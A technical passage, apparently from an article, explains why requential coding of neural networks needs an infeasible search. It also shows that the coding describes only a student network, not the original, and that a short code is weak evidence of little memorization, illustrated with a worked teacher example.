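Transmitting a real network this way is impractical because the sender would have to search through around 2 to the power of the divergence, in bits, between the student and the teacher. At 20 tokens per weight and 1 bit per weight, the divergence averages 0.05 bits per token. For a batch of 524,288 tokens, a size that Qiu and colleagues use, it comes to about 26,000 bits, and no computer could check 2²⁶⁰⁰⁰ candidates.

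Selecting text in smaller blocks would make the search feasible but lengthen the code. If the sender selected 200 tokens at a time, at the same divergence of 0.05 bits per token, each block would have a divergence of 10 bits and require a search through about 1,000 candidates. By the formulas of Qiu and colleagues, encoding would take nearly 700 times as long as ordinary training, and the code would be about 2.2 times as long as the ideal. With blocks of 400 tokens, the code would be only 1.7 times as long as the ideal, but encoding would take about 700,000 times as long as training. In either case, decoding takes about as long as ordinary training, since the receiver generates only the selected samples.

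A better algorithm is unlikely to remove the problem in general. *Fast Relative Entropy Coding with A\* coding* (2022) cites a proof by Agustsson and Theis that, without further assumptions, the expected time must grow exponentially with the divergence. For methods that select exactly from a list of candidates, *Data Compression with Relative Entropy Coding* (2025) proves a lower limit on the expected time that depends on the largest ratio between the two probabilities and can be much higher. In the coin example, that ratio is 1.5 for one toss and about 2⁵⁸⁵⁰⁰⁰ for a million tosses, although the divergence for a million tosses is only 189,000 bits.

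*Data Compression with Stochastic Codes* (2026) explains that faster algorithms exist for distributions with special structure. One works when the ratio between the two probabilities rises to a single peak and then falls, but it isn't obvious how to arrange batches of text to meet that condition.

None of this affects the bound on K, because a short program counts even if nobody can find it. The published code lengths are therefore calculated for codes that exist in principle. Qiu and colleagues have not produced the list of numbers for any of these networks.

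### What the code leaves out about the original network

Requential coding describes the student's weights, which differ from those of a network trained on the real data. For the original weights, the best available bounds on description length still come from the original recipe and a plain list of the weights. If a developer trains a network on samples from another model, a common practice called distillation, requential coding can describe that network exactly, provided the network learns only from the samples and not from the teacher's full probabilities. For any other network, it can describe only a student trained to imitate that network, which is a lossy copy.

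Even for the student, the code can be much too long. Qiu and colleagues point out that it still includes information the student has forgotten. If a network first learns French and then forgets it while training on English, the messages that taught it French remain in the code. The length also depends on the choice of teachers, and Qiu and colleagues expect better choices to shorten it substantially. A long code may therefore reflect poorly chosen teachers rather than a complex student, and comparisons between datasets need to use the same procedure for each.

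A short code is also weak evidence that the original network memorized little. The student learns only from what the teacher generates, and a teacher may rarely generate what it has memorized. Suppose a teacher has memorized 36,000 random sequences of 64 tokens, each token drawn from a vocabulary of 2,048. If the first three tokens match a memorized sequence, the teacher completes it perfectly. Otherwise, it guesses uniformly. The remaining 61 tokens of each sequence contain 671 bits, so the teacher has memorized about 24 million bits.

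There are 8.6 billion possible three-token openings. When the teacher generates text from scratch, only about one sample in 240,000 begins like a memorized sequence. The teacher's average divergence from a student that guesses uniformly is less than 0.003 bits per sample. A student trained on a million samples would see about four of the memorized sequences, and selecting the samples would take under 3,000 bits before overhead. Yet anyone could extract any of the 36,000 memorized sequences in full by prompting the teacher with that sequence's first three tokens.
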